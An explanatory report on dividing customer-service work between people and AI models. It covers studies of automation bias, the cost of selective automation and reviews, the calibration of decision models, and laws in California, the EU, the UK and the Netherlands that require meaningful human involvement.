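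Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents, also found that more training protected against automation bias. The sample was small, and the residents worked from written cases instead of images.

Professionals can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with only conventional resources. Training physicians only to be more suspicious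 of AI might make this problem worse.

The error rates in these experiments are a poor guide to current models. The researchers set the tutoring AI's error rate at 20%, and the radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases. In the film study, newer models often correctly answered the questions that Step 3.5 Flash had failed, although all three that the researchers tried failed the hardest one. If fatigue caused the decline in the coding test, the decline also fits the earlier concern that people catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

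### People and AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines whether such losses are typical by combining 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

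| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when people alone were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for tasks that involved deciding | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involved creating | +0.19 |

AI usually helped people, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. One set of experiments shows how this depends on skill. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

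"Deciding" meant choosing from a fixed set of answers, while "creating" meant producing something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain for creating came from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creating and deciding was statistically significant. The researchers think this difference arose because creative work can be shared, with the person supplying an idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

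By this definition, an employee who picks one of four remedies is deciding, and so is one who approves a finished reply unchanged, as Taobao's workers usually did when they used a suggestion. The better results for creation tasks therefore don't apply to every product in which a model writes text. They apply more naturally to an employee who explains what the reply should achieve and lets the model write it.

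Most of the AI in that analysis was not generative. In October 2026, the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. Online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so experiments with them may understate the benefit for employees.

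Results were also better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the explanation for creative work. At the shop, the model could look up the delivery record and calculate the cost of each remedy, and the employee could judge whether a cracked lamp is safe to keep. The employee would then contribute something the model lacks instead of repeating its decision.

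## Klarna, automated refunds and letting software decide the easy cases

Companies can also divide the work by case, using selective automation. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, tried this on a very large scale.

### Klarna's assistant and its human agents

In February 2024, Klarna announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, matched human agents on customer satisfaction and cut repeat enquiries by 25%. Customers finished their chats in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. The company expected the assistant to improve profit by $40 million that year.

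Klarna's figure of 700 agents is an estimate of workload, not job losses, and it fits poorly with the other numbers. At 160 hours a month each, 700 agents work 112,000 hours, or about three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Customers seemed to save nine minutes, so the original 11 minutes probably included time when the agent was waiting or serving someone else. The assistant may also have handled the easier conversations. When Taobao gave standard requests to AI in a randomised experiment, customers came back about as often as before and gave lower ratings.

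In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers remotely on flexible hours, and Siemiatkowski wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person. Klarna had already said in 2024 that customers could choose a live agent. It kept its AI assistant and still automated most of its chats while spending more on the ones that needed people, though many people read the change as a retreat from AI. In November 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million.

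### Refund agents from Amazon Web Services

Choosing which cases software decides matters more when the software can also pay out money. In November 2025, *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025), from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, gave the example of AI customer service agents that could process a refund without human intervention. On the same day, AWS's *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025) described software that looks up the order, calculates the refund and guides a human representative through the return.

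AWS extended the automated version on November 30, 2026. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes how it handles a customer who received the wrong item. The agent verifies the order, confirms the mistake, generates a return address and issues the refund. It passes the case to a person only if the refund exceeds a limit the business approved in advance or the case requires human judgment.

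Ordinary code can enforce the first condition. If the online shop sets the limit at $60, the agent can't pay out $240 for a lamp, however persuasive the customer is. But the limit doesn't show whether the customer is owed the $60. A customer could also collect three refunds of $55 in a month, so the shop would want a second limit on each customer's total. A limit on refunds doesn't prevent wrongful refusals, because the shop spends nothing when it refuses. A customer whom the agent wrongly denies $240 needs another way to reach an employee. According to Customer Experience Dive, either the customer or the agent could start the handoff in earlier versions of the product.

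The second condition is harder to apply, because someone has to decide which cases require judgment. AWS also introduced tools for identifying agents that hand too many cases to people. These could help a shop find an agent that escalates simple returns, but an agent that never escalates would look excellent by that measure, so the shop would also have to count the wrong decisions agents make alone.

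### When a review is worth its cost

To work out which cases need a person, let *p* be the model's confidence that its answer is right, *L* the cost of an error, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *r* the cost of a review. Without review, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. With review, the shop pays *r* and still bears the errors that the reviewer misses, which cost (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*L* on average. Review therefore saves (1 − *p*)*Lc* in errors, and the shop should automate when

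(1 − *p*) × *L* × *c* < *r*

Suppose an error costs $60, the reviewer catches 70% of errors, and a review costs $4 (eight minutes at $30 an hour). The shop should automate if the model's confidence is above 1 − 4/(0.7 × 60), or about 0.905.

| Model's confidence | Errors that a review prevents, in dollars | Cost of the review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $0.42 | $4 | Automate |
| 0.95 | $2.10 | $4 | Automate |
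| 0.90 | $4.20 | $4 | Review |
| 0.70 | $12.60 | $4 | Review |

The threshold rises with the cost of an error, from 0.714 for a $20 error to 0.976 for a $240 error. If an error costs less than $5.71, a review costs more than it can save, even when the model's answer is certain to be wrong. The rule doesn't account for correct answers that the reviewer makes wrong. If that happens to 1% of correct answers, at $60 each, the threshold for a $60 error falls slightly, to 0.892.

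Suppose the shop receives 10,000 complaints. The model is 98% confident about 8,000 of them and 80% confident about the other 2,000, and it is right exactly that often.

| Arrangement | Errors left | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 560 | $33,600 | $0 | $33,600 |
| Review of every case | 168 | $10,080 | $40,000 | $50,080 |
| Selective automation | 280 | $16,800 | $8,000 | $24,800 |

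Selective automation costs the least but leaves more errors than reviewing everything. Preventing the extra 112 errors would cost $32,000 in reviews, or about $286 each. That is too much if $60 is the full cost of an error, but not if the $60 covers only the shop's own losses and customers lose another $300. The shop can also be liable for wrong answers it sends automatically, as Air Canada was.

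Selective automation may also make reviewers more alert. In this example, one in five complaints that reach an employee contains an error, compared with about one in 18 if the employee sees everything. People tend to miss rare errors, so employees could catch a larger share of them when they review fewer complaints, but the share could also fall because these complaints are the difficult ones.

### How a decision model arrives at a probability

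The rule requires a number for *p*, which a written reply doesn't contain. A decision model returns that number for each listed option. TypeSafe released the first commercial decision model, Jev, in September 2026. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (Weisser and Lukassen, 2026) reports that about 17 companies offered one within two months.

Allahyar and colleagues explain how their model, GLiDE, works. The software joins the customer's message, the question and the possible answers into one text, with a short code in front of each answer. The model reads the text once and calculates a score for every code. The software discards the scores of codes that aren't on the list and converts the rest into probabilities:

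probability of option *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) ÷ the sum of exp(*z*) over all listed options

Here *z* is an option's score. If a refund scores 2, a replacement 0 and escalation −1, their probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. GLiDE writes no text and doesn't reason step by step, so an answer takes about a tenth of a second. To make up for the missing reasoning, its developers trained it to imitate the probabilities of a slower model, which had reasoned through the questions that were difficult for it.

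Only the differences between scores affect the result, so scores of −5, −7 and −8 also produce 84%, 11% and 4%. The 84% therefore means that a refund fits the complaint better than the other two options, but all three may fit badly. If the shop adds "None of these" with a score of 3 and the other options keep their original scores, "None of these" gets 70% and the refund drops to 26%.

A shop can ask an ordinary language model to state a probability instead of using a decision model. On the messages Weisser and Lukassen tested, the stated probabilities were about as reliable as the decision model's.

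### When 98% confidence means 88%

The threshold works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated. Suppose the shop's model is still 98% confident about the 8,000 complaints but is right about only 88% of them. The software still automates them because it can't detect the difference. It now makes 960 errors instead of 160, and selective automation costs $72,800, more than the $64,480 it would cost to review everything. If the model is underconfident, the shop spends $4 each on checking answers that are nearly always right.

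A model can be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Jev's gap was about three percentage points on simulated business workflows and on requests to a virtual assistant, but 25 points on four social-science tasks, such as predicting whether an online discussion would turn into a personal attack.

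Adding options can have the same effect. Kev-9B, another decision model, comes with a setting that makes its probabilities less extreme. Its developers fitted that setting to questions with few options, and on a question with 150 options it increased the gap from 5 points to 38. A shop that expands its list of remedies should therefore check the calibration again before reusing the old threshold.

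Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification*, found a similar problem in data from Dialpad, the contact-centre software company where they work. One task was to choose one of 30 labels for the outcome of a call. GPT-6-Luna-Decisions, OpenAI's decision model, gave at least 90% confidence to 44% of its answers, but only 75% of those were right. With the shop's figures, reviewing one of these answers would cost $4 and prevent $10.50 in errors on average. Some of the apparent errors may come from the company's stored labels, because nobody documented how Dialpad's staff or software assigned them. No model in the study agreed with more than 55.2% of the labels on this task.

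On a different task, identifying what a customer wanted, Jev was right 97.1% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%. The same cut-off would be reasonable for sorting requests but would lead to too many mistakes in recording outcomes. The shop needs to test the threshold for each task separately, on cases where it already knows the right answer.

### Customers who say they want to leave

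Weisser and Lukassen tested 16 decision models, seven language models and two simpler classifiers on messages to a telephone company's chatbot. The systems had to decide whether a customer intended to leave, which companies call churn. Some messages were tricky because they named two companies. For example, "I want to switch from Swisscom to Salt" means that Swisscom may lose a customer and Salt may gain one.

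The researchers sorted each system's answers from most to least confident. They then found the largest share that the system could decide alone while staying at least 95% accurate. For six leading decision models, that share was between 96% and 100%. GPT-6.2 Sol, the best language model in the test, also reached 100%. Other decision models did much worse, with GPT-6 Luna Decisions reaching 59% and Solar Decide 25%. A company would therefore gain little from choosing a decision model without testing it.

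The messages were easier than a company's real traffic in some respects. They averaged about eight words, and crowd workers had written them for a game-like chatbot. The test used 231 different messages, some paired with more than one company, for 317 decisions in all. The messages had been public since 2018, so some models may have learned from them. The researchers also measured the 96% to 100% accuracy on the same messages they used to set the cut-off, and they warn that accuracy on new messages would usually be lower.

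Even when a system averages 95% accuracy, some of its answers may also not be worth automating. Suppose it answers 90 messages with 99% accuracy and another ten with 60% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is just over 95%, so by the study's measure it could decide all 100. But if an error costs $60, reviewing the ten doubtful messages would prevent $16.80 in errors per message and cost $4 per message. The shop should apply its threshold to each message and use the average to check the result.

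The six leading models took between 0.26 and 0.60 seconds per answer and cost at most five cents per 1,000 decisions, compared with 68 cents for GPT-6.2 Sol. The price difference matters to a company that scans millions of messages, but it is tiny for refunds, where 1,000 human reviews cost $4,000 and a single error costs $60. The more expensive model is worth the extra 63 cents if it prevents even one more error in 1,000 complaints.

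### Requests that fit none of the options

Every message in the churn study had a right answer of yes or no, whereas Rafe and Das tested what happens when the right answer isn't on the list. They gave each model 600 virtual assistant requests that each matched one of 150 listed purposes, and 200 that matched none. They set each model's threshold on separate data, aiming for a 5% error rate on the matching requests.

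With that threshold, Jev answered 92% of the matching requests and got 4.7% of those wrong. It also accepted 31% of the requests that fitted none of the 150 handlers and sent them to one anyway. If one request in ten fitted no handler, about 8% of Jev's automatic answers would be wrong, although the shop had aimed for 5%.

Adding an "out of scope" option reduced the share of unmatched requests that Jev accepted from 31% to 19.5%, and Jev still answered about as many of the matching requests. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight language model, accepted only 3.5% of unmatched requests with the same option. Kev-9B accepted 1.5% without it, but answered only 61% of the matching requests. The option is easy to add and clearly helps, but some smaller models almost never chose it. The shop has to test it with complaints that fit none of its remedies, such as a message about a cut hand.

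Dialpad's study found the same weakness in most of the decision models it tested. The table shows how often some of the tested systems picked the right purpose when it was listed, and how often they correctly indicated that none fitted.

| System | Right when a purpose fitted | Right when none fitted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenJev (decision model) | 92.2% | 27.1% |
| Jev (decision model) | 92.1% | 21.5% |
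| Gemini-Decision-1 (decision model) | 83.3% | 86.8% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (language model) | 86.4% | 84.7% |

Eight of the nine decision models recognised between 6% and 27% of the requests that fit none of the options. Gemini-Decision-1 recognised more, but it was less accurate on the other requests. By these figures, it makes fewer errors overall than Jev only if more than about 12% of requests fit none of the options. The share in the test was 19%, but the customer messages for this task were synthetic, so a company should measure its own share. It should also consider that sending an injured customer a refund form may do more harm than confusing two ordinary requests.

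Raising the threshold would not solve the problem. Jev made 14 errors on this task with at least 90% confidence, and in 12 of them it assigned a purpose to a request that had none.

A shop with many past complaints and reliable labels can instead train its own classifier. In Rafe and Das's test, a small language model trained on labelled examples classified 95.3% of the matching requests correctly, compared with 91.3% for Jev. It was also better at telling matching requests from unmatched ones. The trained classifiers in the churn study did poorly, but they used simpler methods and had only a few hundred examples.

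Rafe and Das also tried a stricter way to set the threshold. Like conformal prediction, it uses past cases with known answers, and it accepts a threshold only if a statistical test gives 90% confidence that the error rate on similar new cases will be no more than 5%. With this guarantee, Jev could answer 53% of the matching requests instead of 93%. On the simulated workflows, which included customer service and invoice processing, the share fell from 17% to 8%. Part of the reason the workflow figures are low is that the labels came from another language model, whose new answers agreed with its earlier ones only 73.5% of the time, so no system could easily keep its error rate within 5%.

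### Consistent answers and repeated mistakes

The case for automating simple complaints is strong even without the best model. A customer with a $15 claim gets the money in seconds, and the shop doesn't spend $4 deciding whether to pay it. Software also decides identical complaints more consistently than tired employees do. When Rafe and Das repeated yes-or-no questions, Jev changed its answer about 1.3% of the time, and the open-weight decision models never did.

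Small changes in how options are presented can remove this consistency. The researchers gave each option a short name and a description, then put the name "yes" on the description that meant no, and vice versa. Jev's choice changed on half of the workflow questions because it often followed the name instead of the description. With neutral names, the problem almost disappeared. A shop should therefore avoid names that conflict with their descriptions, such as "approve" for an option that approves a refusal.

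Consistency also spreads mistakes, because software that misapplies the photograph rule does so in every case until someone notices, while an employee who misreads it makes errors only in their own cases. Rare errors can also be much larger than the average. If 99% of errors cost $60 and 1% cost $6,000, the average is about $119 and the threshold rises from 0.905 to 0.952. The shop might never see a $6,000 error in a small test, so a fixed limit on payments protects it better than a more careful estimate of the average.

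Customers can learn how the software decides. If it pays claims below $60 whenever someone reports a cracked base, people may start reporting cracks that don't exist. The model's confidence is based on past complaints, most of them honest, so it would stay high while the model's accuracy fell. Courier records and the customer's claim history are harder to fake than the wording of a message, so the shop should make automatic refunds depend on them.

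Employees may also lose skills if software takes all the simple cases. New employees would have no routine complaints to practise on, and nobody would see ordinary ones regularly. Yet these employees would have to take over if the software failed. The studies above measured the software's accuracy but not employees' skills, so the size of this loss is unknown.

Random checks help with several of these problems. Suppose the shop takes the 8,000 complaints the model is confident about and sends one in 20 to an employee, without showing the model's answer. The 400 checks cost $1,600. They would include about eight errors if the model is wrong 2% of the time, and about 48 if it is wrong 12% of the time. Even employees who find only 70% of the errors would notice the difference. They would also get practice with ordinary complaints, and customers who invent claims would know that an employee might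 check them.

### When too many cases wait for a person

A review costs $4 only if an employee is free to do it. An employee who takes eight minutes per review can finish 60 in an eight-hour day, so four employees can finish 240. If 300 complaints a day fall below the threshold, the backlog grows by 60 a day. After ten working days, 600 customers are waiting, and a new complaint takes two and a half days to reach the front of the queue.

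Each additional review then makes everyone behind it wait longer. The shop can account for the delay by adding its cost to *r*. On a quiet day, when the shop is paying employees who have nothing else to do, the true cost of a review may be well below $4.

| Situation | Cost of one more review | Automate above |
|---|---|---|
| Employees are idle | $1 | 0.976 |
| Normal day | $4 | 0.905 |
| Long queue | $10 | 0.762 |

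Lowering the threshold slightly would cost the shop little. If the model's confidence in the 60 extra complaints is between 0.85 and 0.905, automating them instead of reviewing them costs at most $2.30 each. The shop can also change the order of the queue. The employee should review a $240 claim with 93% confidence before a $20 claim with 60% confidence, even though the model is more confident about the larger claim. Reviewing the larger claim prevents about $11.80 in errors, compared with $5.60 for the smaller one.

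Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, study this problem mathematically. In their model, every request goes first to a chatbot, and the company chooses how much to spend on the attempt. Spending more makes success more likely. Requests that the chatbot doesn't resolve wait for a single human agent, in a separate queue for each type of request. The company tries to keep both the chatbot's costs and the number of unfinished requests low.

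The agent can keep up only if the following sum, over all types of request, is no more than 1:

share of requests × share the chatbot fails to resolve ÷ chance that the agent finishes one per time step

One request arrives in each time step. Suppose 80% of requests are routine. The chatbot fails on 10% of these, and the agent has a 0.5 chance of finishing one in each step, so it takes two steps on average. The chatbot fails on 70% of the other, difficult requests, and the agent has a 0.2 chance of finishing one in each step, so it takes five steps on average. Each time step therefore brings an average of 0.16 + 0.70 = 0.86 steps of work for the agent, who can keep up. If the difficult share rises to 30%, the average becomes 1.19, and the queue grows without limit even though the number of requests hasn't changed. The shop would then need a better chatbot or another employee.

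In practice, a company doesn't know these success rates in advance. Montanari and colleagues propose a method that estimates them while it runs and accounts for the current queues in each decision. It beat simpler rules in simulations with invented data. But they assume the company can see when the chatbot has failed. A customer who accepts a wrong refusal never joins the queue, so spending more on a chatbot could appear to relieve the staff while hiding errors.

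Lowering the confidence threshold whenever the queue grows carries the same danger. Complaints often increase because something unusual has happened, such as a new courier breaking lamps or a faulty product injuring people. The shop would then automate more of the unfamiliar complaints, on which the model's confidence is least reliable. Customers who ask for a person, as some laws entitle them to do, also join the queue however confident the model is. The shop could set a minimum threshold and bring in extra people when the queue gets too long. Workers with flexible hours, like those Klarna recruited in 2025, suit this purpose better than a fixed staff because the shop can match their hours to the length of the queue.

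## Laws that require a person with power to decide

From January 1, 2027, large businesses must let customers in California ask for a person, even when their software gives its answer a high confidence score. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, AB 1609, in September 2026. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609*, it covers private businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue across the United States and protects people whose account address is in California. The online shop in the earlier examples is probably too small to be covered.

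### Fifteen minutes to reach an agent

During its regular business hours, a covered business must offer a simple way to request a human agent wherever it provides customer service, including in its chatbot. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day. Once an agent has answered, the business must try to keep any single wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour.

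The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. The law exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, consumer reporting agencies, and telephone and water services that already comply with state rules on service. Its definition of services also excludes those with a free version that people can pay to upgrade, which appears to leave out many apps. Emergencies and unforeseen events excuse a business that can't comply.

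Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the text doesn't specify whether each customer who waits too long is a separate violation. A hundred late connections in one badly staffed afternoon could cost $995,000 if each is a violation, or $5,000 if they count as one. A missed deadline may not be a violation, because commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance count as a good-faith effort.

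According to CalMatters' *AB 1609*, the bill first required a human within five minutes, then within 15, and later added the good-faith standard and the appointment. A business coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, had objected that rigid limits could push employees to put speed before care.

That objection is reasonable. Suppose four employees take eight minutes per customer and together serve 30 an hour. If 40 customers ask for a person in one hour, ten will still be waiting at the end, and the next customer will wait about 20 minutes. The employees could meet the limit by spending six minutes on each case, but they would probably catch fewer errors. Appointments let them keep spending eight minutes on each case, as long as they can clear the backlog by the next day.

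### Reaching a person who can't change the answer

AB 1609 defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides customer service or support for the business. It doesn't require the agent to be able to pay a refund, read the earlier chat or depart from the software's answer. A business could comply by connecting a customer in ten minutes to someone who only repeats the software's refusal.

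Assemblymember Zbur's office (2026), which promoted the bill, argued that automated systems often struggle when a situation requires judgment, flexibility or empathy. A human agent with no discretion can offer empathy, but can't use judgment or be flexible. Moffatt reached an Air Canada employee who admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading, but still got no refund.

The law also doesn't require a human in the loop, since software's refusal can take effect before the customer asks for a person. Suppose software wrongly refuses 100 refunds and 20 of those customers ask for an agent. If agents have full authority and correct 70% of the errors brought to them, they correct 14, a catch rate of 14% over all 100 errors. The 80 customers who never ask get no refund. An earlier California law on food delivery has the same limit. It requires platforms to promptly connect customers with a person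 if automation can't resolve their problem, according to Customer Experience Dive.

*Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) describes California legislation that prohibits employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. This raises the question of how much a person must contribute to the decision before the employer is no longer relying "solely" on AI. European courts have been considering that question for longer.

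### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have a legal effect on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

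In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided how this rule applies when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A bank had refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

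The Court disagreed in Case C-634/21, interpreting "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling closes the gap by making SCHUFA answerable for the score. It doesn't ban credit scores, and it left the German judges to determine whether national law validly authorised the practice.

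### An employee who always picks the top option

Suppose the online shop sells in Europe and uses software to decide which customers' accounts to close for returning too many goods. The software ranks three actions, and an employee clicks the first one every time. The employee formally makes the decision, as OQ's bank did, but the outcome depends almost entirely on the ranking. Under the Court's reasoning, the shop would struggle to argue that the ranking was only preparation for the decision.

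The analogy isn't exact, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies. It fits better if an outside firm scores shoppers for hundreds of shops. That firm might then itself be making the decisions. For review within a single company, the EU's data protection authorities advised in 2018 that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply the software's result. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

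The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took this approach in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the closures as automated decisions.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that review is symbolic. If the software is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, an employee who clicks without reading accepts all 1,000 suggestions, while a careful employee who catches 14 of the errors and rejects no correct suggestions accepts 986. A regulator who looked only at their acceptance rates, 100% and 98.6%, could easily confuse the two. The employer could tell them apart by planting 20 known errors, of which the careless employee would catch none and the careful one about 14.

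Even with three options, the employee has no influence on what happens to the customer if all three close the account, or if the employee must choose from a list that leaves out the right remedy.

Many customer-service decisions may fall outside Article 22. A delayed answer about a $15 refund is unlikely to affect someone significantly, but closing the account they use to earn a living probably does. It is less clear whether Article 22 applies when software refuses a refund that consumer law guarantees, because the refusal arguably concerns a legal right even if the sum is small.

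### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

UK law addresses symbolic review directly. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with provisions that have been in force since February 2026. They treat a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

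The Act doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend on a decision or how often they must disagree with the software. Ministers can make regulations describing cases in which a reviewer's involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has long advised that reviewers should actively weigh a recommendation, consider other relevant factors and have the authority to go against it.

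The UK now generally permits significant automated decisions, which the EU prohibits unless an exception applies. The UK's restrictions are tighter where the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. In the UK, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

A British lender can therefore openly automate a loan decision and provide these safeguards. This is arguably better than paying someone to click "approve" so that the lender can say a person decided. With open automation, the applicant at least learns that software made the decision and can ask for a person to reconsider it. But the applicant has to ask, and people who have been wrongly refused may not know they have grounds to complain.

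### Which systems Article 14 covers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system as well as the decision. Providers of high-risk AI systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output, especially when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on.

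The duty covers only high-risk systems, which the Act defines by use. Most customer service isn't on its list.

| System | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers questions about deliveries | Not normally |
| Software that proposes refunds to an employee | Not normally |
| Contract review tool in a company's legal department | Not normally |
| Software that assesses whether a shopper can repay credit | Yes |
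| Software that ranks job applicants | Yes |
| AI that evaluates support employees' performance | Yes |

Klarna's support assistant and its credit checks can therefore fall under different rules, even though the same customer deals with both. Under the last row, an AI system that scores employees by how often they accept suggestions could itself be high-risk, even if the system that writes the suggestions isn't. Some listed systems are exempt from the high-risk classification if they perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if they profile people.

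These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's requirement that companies make clear when people are dealing with an AI system did take effect on August 2, 2026, as NPO Radio 1's *Bedrijven moeten AI-systeem kenbaar maken* (2026) reports.

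Requiring awareness of automation bias is modest, since people who know about it can still accept wrong suggestions. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of wrong suggestions that people must catch, and a provider might try to meet the awareness requirement with a warning in the manual. The organisations that use the systems have more practical duties, since they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

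The Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If each person independently catches 70% of false matches, only 9% will get past both, but more will get through if both people trust the software for the same reason.

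### The Dutch draft on chatbots

In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP and ACM* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority (AP) and the Dutch consumer and markets authority (ACM) called on organisations that use chatbots for customer service to always offer people a chance to speak to an employee. ACM then invited comments on planned guidelines until May 17, 2026.

The regulators published a draft on November 30. Under the draft, organisations should make clear that the chatbot is a chatbot, make it accessible to everyone, ensure its information is correct, provide effective contact with an employee when needed, and monitor the risks. According to Nieuws.nl's *ACM* (2026), the regulators warned that problems can pile up for people with debts if they don't get a clear answer about a bill or a benefit.

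According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Vastgelopen in de chatbot?* (2026), the regulators prefer that customers can choose between the chatbot and an employee at the start. Alternatively, the chat can have a separate button for reaching an employee. The chatbot should also hand the customer over to an employee after failing to understand a few times. Employees needn't be available day and night, but customers should get an answer within a reasonable time.

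Questions about illness, debt, death or divorce should go to a person immediately. Selective automation routes cases by the model's confidence, but under this policy a grieving customer's question would go to an employee even if the model's confidence in its answer were 99%. Moffatt's question about bereavement fares would presumably have qualified. The employee would still have needed to know the refund rule, so a shop that adopts this policy should give these cases to its best-informed staff, not just its most sympathetic.

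The draft guidelines aren't binding, and a company can't be fined for ignoring them alone, but they rest on binding laws. bz.nl's *AP and ACM concerned about AI chatbots* cites articles of the Dutch Civil Code that require online businesses to provide a direct means of contact and to give consumers their contact details before they enter a contract. DutchNews.nl reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to offer a contact channel that isn't automated, and that the European Commission has been preparing to make similar duties explicit for other businesses. The public can comment on the Dutch draft until January 11, 2027, so its details may change.

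### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that requirements for human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required that people be able to overrule the software, and others required meaningful human involvement. Green found little evidence that people could do what these policies expected.

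If reviewers can't reliably find errors, requiring a reviewer gives the public false reassurance. An agency can adopt software it would otherwise have had to reject, on the assumption that a person will catch the mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

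The shop's own records could be used this way. In the earlier example of a model with a 2% error rate, employees miss 60 errors, and the log shows an employee's approval beside each one. A manager could discipline those employees without asking whether anyone could have done better at the same speed. Holding the company liable to customers, as the tribunal did with Air Canada, protects the customer but doesn't prevent such discipline.

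An insurance case shows that people can sign off on decisions without properly reviewing them. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had signed off on denials of more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, after software flagged a mismatch between the diagnosis and the treatment. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, which is too little time to read a patient's file. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

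The case also supports a reply to Green. The records included the time per decision, so an inspector with access to them could have found the problem. A law can require reviewers to have authority, time and information, and a regulator can check each of these.

| Requirement | What an inspector could ask to see |
|---|---|
| Authority | The largest sum a reviewer may pay without approval, and how often supervisors reverse the reviewer's changes |
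| Time | The number of cases per reviewer each day, and how long each file was open |
| Information | Everything on the reviewer's screen, including whether the customer's original message was available |
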